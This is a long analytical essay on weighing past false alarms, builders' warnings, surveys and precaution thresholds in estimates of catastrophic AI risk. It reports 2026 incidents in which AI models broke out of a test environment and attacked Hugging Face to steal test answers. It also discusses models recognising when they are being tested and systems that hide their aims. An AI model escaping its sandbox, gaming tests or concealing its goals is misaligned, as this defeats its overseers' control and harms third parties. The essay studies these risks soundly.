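People who correctly predicted AI's capabilities deserve more trust about the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that the two skills go together. Suppose that people who judge AI's dangers well predict its capabilities correctly 70 percent of the time, and people who judge them badly do so 50 percent of the time. A correct capability forecast then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If a reader initially gave a forecaster a 20 percent chance of judging the dangers well, one correct forecast should raise that to about 26 percent. If the skills were unrelated, the chance should stay at 20 percent.

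The tournament's near-zero correlation is some reason to suspect a weak link, but it doesn't test the link directly. The accuracy scores covered topics such as hydrogen prices as well as AI, and nobody can yet check the forecasts of existential risk.

Another study by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that near-term events would settle only a small part of the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

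The other inference is that a sceptic can no longer say the capability will never come. This is correct for capabilities that have arrived, such as solving olympiad problems and finding serious flaws in widely used software. Their arrival does much less to weaken the case of sceptics whose main objections concern the later steps. LeCun expects engineers to build systems with no drive to dominate, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on layers of defence, so their arguments don't require AI to remain weak.

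A catastrophe would also require capabilities that AI systems have not yet shown. A system can win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad without being able to overpower humanity, and someone could accept every result in the tournament and still doubt that a system able to overpower humanity is possible. But that person should be less confident than before, because superforecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave the olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance, and it happened within three years. An estimate of 1 or 2 percent for the next large advance would need better support than a general sense that such advances are unlikely.

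In the earlier table, the sceptic about capability put the chance that a dangerous enough system would ever exist at 1 percent. If the forecasting record persuaded this person to raise that figure to 20 percent and leave the later steps alone, their estimated risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.125 to 2.5 percent. The same change to the first step would raise the estimate of a sceptic about harm from 0.001 to 0.02 percent. Past false alarms were mostly mistakes about what would happen once a technology was in use, so they are relevant to which sceptic is right about the later steps.

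## What changes when the builders themselves give the warning?

In 2026, many of the people warning about AI were building it. In the usual story of a false alarm, an outsider gives the warning and a builder dismisses it. Anyone who has heard enough of these stories might start siding with the builders, but with AI that would mean siding with many of the people giving the warning.

### The warnings of 2026

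On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that soon had 1,171 signatures. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They mainly worried that AI systems might soon take over designing better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. They saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would then grow too fast for people to understand or control the results.

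The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing this process. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Their personal comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down together to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it deliberately. Sceptics make the same comparison, so it would be a mistake to count the 1,171 signatures as predictions of extinction.

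A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

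Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity within this decade. Evan Hubinger agreed, put the chance at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

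Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

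Amodei warns the public about AI, but he also rejects some stronger warnings from outsiders. He writes that the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

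### Researchers who are not persuaded

LeCun, who is also a builder, still sees nothing qualitatively different about AI and expects engineers to build it without a drive to dominate. Other researchers dispute what the recent incidents mean. Melanie Mitchell, who took LeCun's side at the Munk Debate, points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. She concludes that OpenAI lacked proper security, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

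Mitchell and Amodei could both be right about the attack. Poor security explains how the models got out, but not why they then attacked another company. Amodei worries about what more capable models with the same inclinations would do, and Mitchell's account doesn't address that. It does suggest that making companies secure their tests would be a less disruptive remedy than slowing the whole industry.

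Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objects that talk of extinction may distract people, intentionally or not, from harms that AI is already causing. Ball gives fraud and deepfakes as examples. This is a reason to spend more time on those harms, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

### Testimony against interest

People seldom invent statements that damage themselves, so courts sometimes accept a second-hand statement they would otherwise exclude if it was clearly against the interest of the person who made it. Companies don't usually warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and by the same reasoning, such a warning deserves more weight than a company's praise for its product.

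The companies have good reason to expect alarm to cost them money. In the two months before the July letter, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of a new model over similar concerns about its capabilities. An executive who wanted officials to leave the company alone would be unlikely to tell them then that AI was becoming hard to control.

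A warning is also stronger evidence when it comes from someone who would not usually give one. Anthropic's founders have talked about the dangers of AI since they started the company, so another warning from Amodei is not very surprising. Altman has been a leading advocate of faster development, which makes his support for a slowdown more informative.

### Warnings as advertising

The other reading is that the warnings help the companies. Science writer Philip Ball suggests that alarm may work as salesmanship, since a technology able to destroy civilisation must be very powerful. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, O'Connell (2026) argues that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help AI companies attract the investment they need.

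Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", answered the September call by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of government approval. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November proposal for legislation "regulatory capture". Some people who want more regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

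Safety rules could favour large companies. A $50 million audit is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $100 million. A slowdown that applies to everyone may also preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic did not sign a letter, published shortly before *Pacing the Frontier*, that defended openly released models, although Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on such models.

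A rule can protect both the public and its sponsor's profits, so even proof of self-interest would not show that the danger was imaginary. People who offer reassurance can have a financial interest too. Companies that sold leaded petrol paid for much of the research on its safety, and Andreessen invests in technology companies. Someone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he has a financial interest should discount their reassurances as well.

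### Evidence that could separate the two readings

An executive's warning about AI is stronger evidence that he believes it if such warnings hurt business. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an executive believes in the danger. If warnings hurt business, perhaps 60 percent of executives who believed in the danger would give one, but only 5 percent of those who didn't. Hearing the warning should then raise the reader's estimate to 92 percent. If warnings are good publicity, and 40 percent of those who didn't believe in the danger would also give one, the estimate should rise only to 60 percent.

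Costly actions are harder to fake. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So he gave up money and no longer had a reason to inflate Anthropic's value. But he still held equity in OpenAI, whose value could rise with excitement about AI and fall with strict regulation.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls this very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it. But the company used the time partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone who stole them would have the model, so a company might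 accept some delay for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones, a much smaller sacrifice.

Critics also look for sacrifices that the companies declined to make. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Amodei was "very concerned" but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead in November, less than two weeks before his second essay. This weakens his testimony somewhat, though someone who thinks a careful company must stay in the race also has a reason to raise money. Continuing to build AI is similarly ambiguous, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on regardless might keep building whether or not it believed its own warning.

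Private statements could help show whether the warnings are sincere, because an advertiser would exaggerate in public and relax in private. Coxon says executives do the opposite, choosing sensible phrases for the press and expressing fear in private. Axios reports that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. But people who talk to reporters know their words may reach the public, so internal emails and minutes would be better evidence. Old statements are useful too. Amodei says he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he had a company to promote. That supports his sincerity, but it also means he was worried before he saw the systems that now alarm others.

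The views of people with nothing to sell are the best check on the theory that the warnings are advertising. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, but it also mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, years before OpenAI or Anthropic had a chatbot to advertise. Most of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey were academics who did not work for a company. Between about 38 and 51 percent of those who answered, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, calls Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". These people may still value attention or research funding, and others without a product to sell, including Mitchell, disagree with them. Even so, it is hard to explain the whole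 warning as advertising.

Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and that technology companies have come to believe their own myth of special genius. Proof that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere would not refute him, because people can sincerely believe a mistaken idea that happens to help their employer.

How strongly a sincere belief counts as evidence depends on who joins these companies. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so its staff probably include an unusual number of people who already took the risk seriously. Suppose 80 percent of such employees would be alarmed if the danger were real and 40 percent would be alarmed if it were not. One sincere alarm would then double the odds that the danger is real, raising a reader's estimate from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. A second colleague's alarm would add less if both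 had read the same books and seen the same tests. Readers of an open letter also can't tell from the signatures how many people declined to sign.

### What builders know

An insider's warning deserves extra weight if it draws on something outsiders cannot see. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being in a test is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers who watch unreleased models every day are well placed to say this, and such awareness affects how far anyone can trust the tests. But when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which anyone could read about. Ball complains that this answer required no inside knowledge, and that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his number. People have little reason to adopt someone else's probability if that person cannot explain it, even though a personal probability needn't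 come from a calculation.

Builders know most about what a system can do and how it behaves, but they have no special knowledge of whether hospitals could keep running during a cyberattack or whether governments would cooperate in time. For example, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, according to Nolan. Security staff who defend networks may therefore be better judges than Amodei of whether AI agents could take over the internet, though they have never faced the more capable agents he has in mind.

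Ball makes the same point about optimistic forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, astonishes drug developers when he predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Amodei expects cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. A reader who doubts these forecasts because AI builders don't run clinical trials should be equally careful with their forecasts of social collapse.

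Insiders have raised false alarms before, and OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was at best several years early. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. In 1974, biologists called for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes, but no known epidemic has come from such work since it resumed.

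### When builders disagree

LeCun and Hinton both helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and they disagree about whether it could destroy us. Someone who has learned from history to trust builders over outsiders still has to decide which builder to believe. Siding with LeCun because builders were usually right to dismiss past alarms would mean trusting builders only when they are reassuring. Those earlier builders were also disagreeing with outsiders, not with colleagues who had worked on the same machines. Hinton's experience doesn't settle the question either, since inventors can misjudge what their inventions will do. When builders raise an alarm, that is a good reason to examine the evidence they cite, but it does not by itself prove them right.

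## How far should the record change an estimate or a decision?

A reader who thinks that past false alarms are relevant to AI, but not decisive, can give them partial weight. Let w be the probability that past alarms are the right guide to the risk. The direct arguments about how AI works are then the right guide with probability 1 − w, and the overall estimate is

p = w × (risk implied by the record) + (1 − w) × (risk implied by the direct arguments).

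Suppose, for illustration, that the record implies a risk of 0.1 percent and the direct arguments imply 10 percent. If the record has a weight w of 0.8 and the direct arguments have the remaining 0.2, the estimate is 0.08 + 2 = 2.08 percent. If w is 0.99, the estimate is about 0.2 percent.

Nearly all of the 2.08 percent comes from the direct arguments, although they have only a fifth of the weight. The record contributes as much as they do only when its weight, w, reaches about 0.99. Someone who is fairly sure that history is the right guide should therefore have an estimate about 20 times as high as one based on history alone.

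A weighted geometric mean would give only 0.25 percent when w is 0.8. That might be a reasonable way to merge two people's opinions, but here w is the probability that one of two accounts is correct, so the rules of probability require the ordinary weighted average. The formula for errors in safety calculations follows from the same rule.

It is also easy to discount the direct arguments twice. A forecaster whose estimate is 10 percent may have started at 30 percent and lowered it after considering past false alarms. Applying w to that 10 percent would count the same false alarms again.

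### What would justify a high or a low weight

Giving the record of false alarms a high weight, w, would be reasonable if someone collected past warnings fairly, found that most were false, and showed that the warnings about AI rest on the same mistake. It would also be reasonable if AI's failures stayed small and repairable as systems became more capable. A low w would be reasonable if the old warnings were false for reasons that don't apply to AI.

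*Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay on why people disagree about the risk, gives one such reason. People have overcome famine, storms, bacteria and dangerous machines because intelligence is so powerful, but a rogue AI, unlike those threats, could make plans against them. The essay concludes that the more someone believes people can overcome any challenge, the more they should worry about a machine with the same ability. This is a good reason to lower w for stories about loss of control, but a weaker one for misuse, because people have long experience of intelligent enemies.

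Sceptics can argue for a high w by saying that the case for catastrophe depends on too many steps. Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests and found that pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. If each premise independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 54 percent for the pessimists and 56 percent for the optimists. The structure of an argument can matter more than its length. LeCun reached his conclusion by three separate routes, so it could survive the failure of one, whereas Yampolskiy's depended on a single chain.

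The forecasting record also bears slightly on w. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. People have therefore done badly when they expected AI to develop as slowly as most things do. But these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, whereas w concerns the damage that will result.

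The strangeness of a claim is a poor reason for a high w. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson asks whether he doubts Yudkowsky's scenario only because he is an academic conformist, afraid to endorse anything weird. He answers that he has said things in public far more likely to get him into trouble. Few people who dismiss the scenario seem to ask themselves whether they do so only because it is weird.

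New evidence should multiply the odds behind w by its likelihood ratio. With w at 0.8, the odds are four to one that history is the right guide. Suppose a system passed every safety test and then secretly attacked its developer, and that this was five times as probable if the direct arguments were the right guide as it was if history was. The odds would become four to five, w would fall to 0.44, and the estimate would rise to 5.6 percent. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would raise w from 0.8 to 0.95 and lower the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

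### What people currently estimate

The direct arguments don't give an agreed probability of catastrophe, so people often turn to surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about what to do, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

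According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the best-known survey of probability estimates is the one Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 participating researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 percent for another of that year's questions, which was limited to the next 100 years.

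The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. If 90 people say 5 percent and 10 say 100 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is 14.5 percent. Someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that w requires an ordinary average, but may prefer the median if they suspect that the highest answers were careless.

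The headlines quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the result as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the question also covered outcomes that people would survive. Asking for a number may also make extinction seem more prominent in researchers' minds than it is. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how over 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that existential risk was not their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and worry more about something already happening.

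Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, conducted in February 2026, 59 people gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them probably would not have chosen to work on AI safety if they had thought the risk negligible.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares used the wording of the 2023 survey but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates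 and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about this book, so the results are weak evidence of what people in general think, but they do show how much an hour of argument can change a newcomer's estimate.

Some estimates come with conditions that are easily lost when the estimates are repeated. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was for the next decade. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they differ in time frame and conditions.

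In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's population would be five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before so many people died.

### Why 241 language models are not 241 witnesses

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The models' answers varied far less than the human researchers' answers had.

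The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk because they learned from much of the same writing, which probably included published surveys. In 18 percent of the explanations they gave, they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also use similar methods to train models to give acceptable answers. Kauk therefore thinks the 10 percent estimate is unlikely to be an independent judgement and may be roughly an average of what people have written.

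Under a standard formula, n estimates that all have a correlation of ρ with one another carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, estimates from 241 models carry about as much information as two independent estimates. If the models' answers all came from the same human surveys, a reader who had already seen those surveys would learn almost nothing more from the models.

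Copying is a weaker explanation for why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimates rose from 7.0 percent for a typical cheap model to 13.2 percent for a typical expensive one. The more capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may reflect more of the literature that warns of it. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which is some reason to doubt that improving ability explains the difference.

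### From a probability to a decision

A person can think that a catastrophe is very unlikely and still want a precaution against it, as people do when they insure their houses. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction e of the expected loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − e)L, plus the cost C. The precaution is worth taking if

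p(1 − e)L + C < pL, or p > C / (eL).

If C is 1, e is 0.5 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2 percent. The estimate of 2.08 percent is about ten times the threshold. With w at 0.99, the estimate is 0.199 percent, just below the threshold. In this example, a reader has to be about 99 percent sure that history is the right guide before rejecting the precaution.

The table shows how the threshold changes with the precaution. The loss L is 1,000 throughout.

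| Precaution | Cost | Fraction of the loss removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and somewhat effective | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Cheap but nearly useless | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10% |
| Very expensive and effective | 50 | 0.5 | 10% |

People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about a policy because they disagree about e. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury objects to a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". If a pause in one country removed only 5 percent of the loss instead of 50, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.2 to 2 percent. If the pause let a less careful developer take the lead, e would be negative, and no estimate of the risk, however high, could justify the pause. An agreement that included China would restore much of the benefit.

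Few surveys ask people for a threshold as well as a probability, but IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports one that asked national security professionals for both. Of those surveyed, 61 percent put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. The survey closed before AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

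### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A critic can object that the threshold formula justifies almost any precaution if L is large enough. Some philosophers count the loss of all future generations, which might make L ten million billion instead of 1,000. The threshold in the example then falls to about one in 5 million billion. Anyone who imagined a way for the world to end could then demand a precaution against it, and nobody could be confident that the probability was low enough to refuse. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

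This is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies probabilities by losses without limit. One answer is that extreme possibilities exist on both sides. If a one-in-a-trillion chance that AI destroys the world counts in favour of a ban, then a one-in-a-trillion chance that the ban leaves the world defenceless against some other catastrophe counts against it. If we can't tell which chance is larger, the calculation favours neither choice. Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. Any threshold is arbitrary, but most people behave as if they had one.

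The case for precautions against AI doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than 2 percent a year. But the objection succeeds against someone who accepts LeCun's comparison with an asteroid, at about one in 100 million, and still wants the precaution. With L at 1,000, the expected benefit would be 0.000005 and the cost would be 1. Only a vastly larger L could reverse that result, and raising L is no substitute for evidence of a higher risk.

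### What a false alarm costs

A precaution against an imaginary danger uses up trust and attention as well as money. If officials restrict AI over a catastrophe that never comes, people may ignore the next warning, which might be about a real pandemic. Journalists and legislators who spend time on extinction also have less time for problems such as fraud. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that the industry's favourite statistic distracts people from what is really going on.

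This cost belongs in the calculation. Let F be the further damage that the precaution does if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The precaution is then worth taking if peL is greater than C + (1 − p)F, so the threshold becomes

p > (C + F) / (eL + F).

If F is 4 in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 0.2 percent to about 1 percent. The estimate of 2.08 percent still exceeds it, but one of 0.5 percent no longer does. Spending also adds up across alarms. A society that spent 1 unit on each of 1,000 warnings would lose as much as it would in one catastrophe. The history of false alarms is most useful here, because it discourages people from spending on every vivid warning.

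How much trust a false alarm destroys depends on its wording. Someone who says that a danger has a 2 percent chance of being real, and proposes a modest precaution, has not made a mistake if nothing happens, whereas someone who announces that everyone will be dead in three years will look foolish if they aren't. But the public may remember both warnings the same way, and a careful forecaster can't control how the press reports a forecast.

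### What delay costs

Delay can cause deaths as well as prevent them. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveys American voters, presents arguments for and against early rules. Opponents argue that premature rules would forfeit AI's benefits and give up strategic ground to China. Supporters argue that failures people can manage today will become intolerable once AI runs critical infrastructure or its own further development. The first argument concerns C, and the second concerns both p and L.

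As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligent AI would prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year, so that each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If a one-year delay halved the risk of extinction, it would save lives on average whenever the risk was above 0.15 percent. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 7.5 percent.

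The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay, with superintelligence arriving in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would result in 60 million more deaths on the same assumptions. A delay that halved the risk would justify those deaths only if the risk was above 1.5 percent. The reader with w at 0.8 should accept such a delay, and the reader with w at 0.99 should not.

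Both the tenth and the half are guesses. Hospitals may get many of the benefits from AI that falls well short of superintelligence, in which case delay would do less harm. Counting future generations would also lower the threshold, but it would bring back the problem of enormous losses. However, ten years of work might do little to make AI safer if nobody knew which problems to solve.

### Invented numbers

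Narayanan and Kapoor reject these probabilities as a basis for policy, and Shendruk objects that a figure like Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific without any data behind it. She handles the figure casually herself, giving the deadline as 2030 although Hubinger said "within the next decade". All the calculations above could also mislead readers by sounding scientific, since they turn guesses about w, e and L into results with decimal places.

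The best protection is to use a range. Someone who is confident only that the risk is between 0.5 and 20 percent should take a precaution with a threshold of 0.2 percent and refuse one with a threshold of 40 percent. If the threshold is 5 percent, the range doesn't settle the decision, and it is better to admit this than to pick a convenient number. A government that refuses to state a probability is still judging the risk. If it accepts the cost and benefits in the example but turns the precaution down, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.2 percent.

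Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is very worried about AI but has more sympathy than most of her allies for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. She compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours because people with different biases need evidence they can all accept. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Governments could still act on that consensus, but a consensus about AI that formed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

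*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which is also the main weakness of the argument from false alarms. To make the guesses more disciplined, it proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers for similar estimates. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack had ever occurred. The method could also reduce excessive fear, since some frightening stories become implausible once somebody has to fill in the details. But the underwriters would have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, so their figures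 would still be guesses, though other people could check each step.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people infer from this uncertainty that there is little to worry about. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can predict the effects of so large a change, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), argued that "it will be fine" does not follow from "nobody knows what will happen". If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring. Alexander put the risk from AI at 33 percent, so he too expected things to probably go well.

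Cowen is right that uncertainty is a reason to doubt any particular story. A detailed account of how AI kills everyone in mid-2030 is almost certainly wrong in its details. But the total risk includes every way a catastrophe could happen. Fifty stories with a 0.1 percent chance each would add up to 5 percent if no two could both come true. We can't estimate the risk just by counting stories, though, because people can also imagine any number of futures in which AI does no great harm.

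A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* argued that real uncertainty should move both optimists and pessimists toward less extreme estimates. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.01 percent or 99.9 percent is claiming to know a great deal about AI.

### Cheap and reversible precautions

People need less certainty for a precaution they can later abandon. Suppose a monitoring rule costs 1 unit a year for 30 years and would remove half of a loss of 1,000. If nobody can repeal it, it costs 30 and the threshold is 6 percent. Now suppose that after two years everyone will know whether the danger is real, and that governments will repeal the rule if it is not. They then pay 30 if the danger is real and only 2 if it is imaginary, so the rule is worth having if

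500p > 30p + 2(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above about 0.4 percent.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for work on ways to slow AI development, which would not commit anyone to using them. If the danger proved imaginary, the government would have wasted some research money. A delay until 2040 would be much harder to undo, since the lost years could not be recovered and patients would have died waiting for a cure.

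Some precautions are harder to reverse than they look. A new regulator acquires staff and allies who will defend it, and a country that gives up its technical lead for two years may never regain it. Failing to take a precaution can also be irreversible. For example, a company cannot recall the copies of a model's weights that other people downloaded after it published them. The calculation for the monitoring rule also depends on reliable evidence arriving within two years. If a dangerous system could hide its aims for longer than that, governments might repeal the rule just before they needed it.
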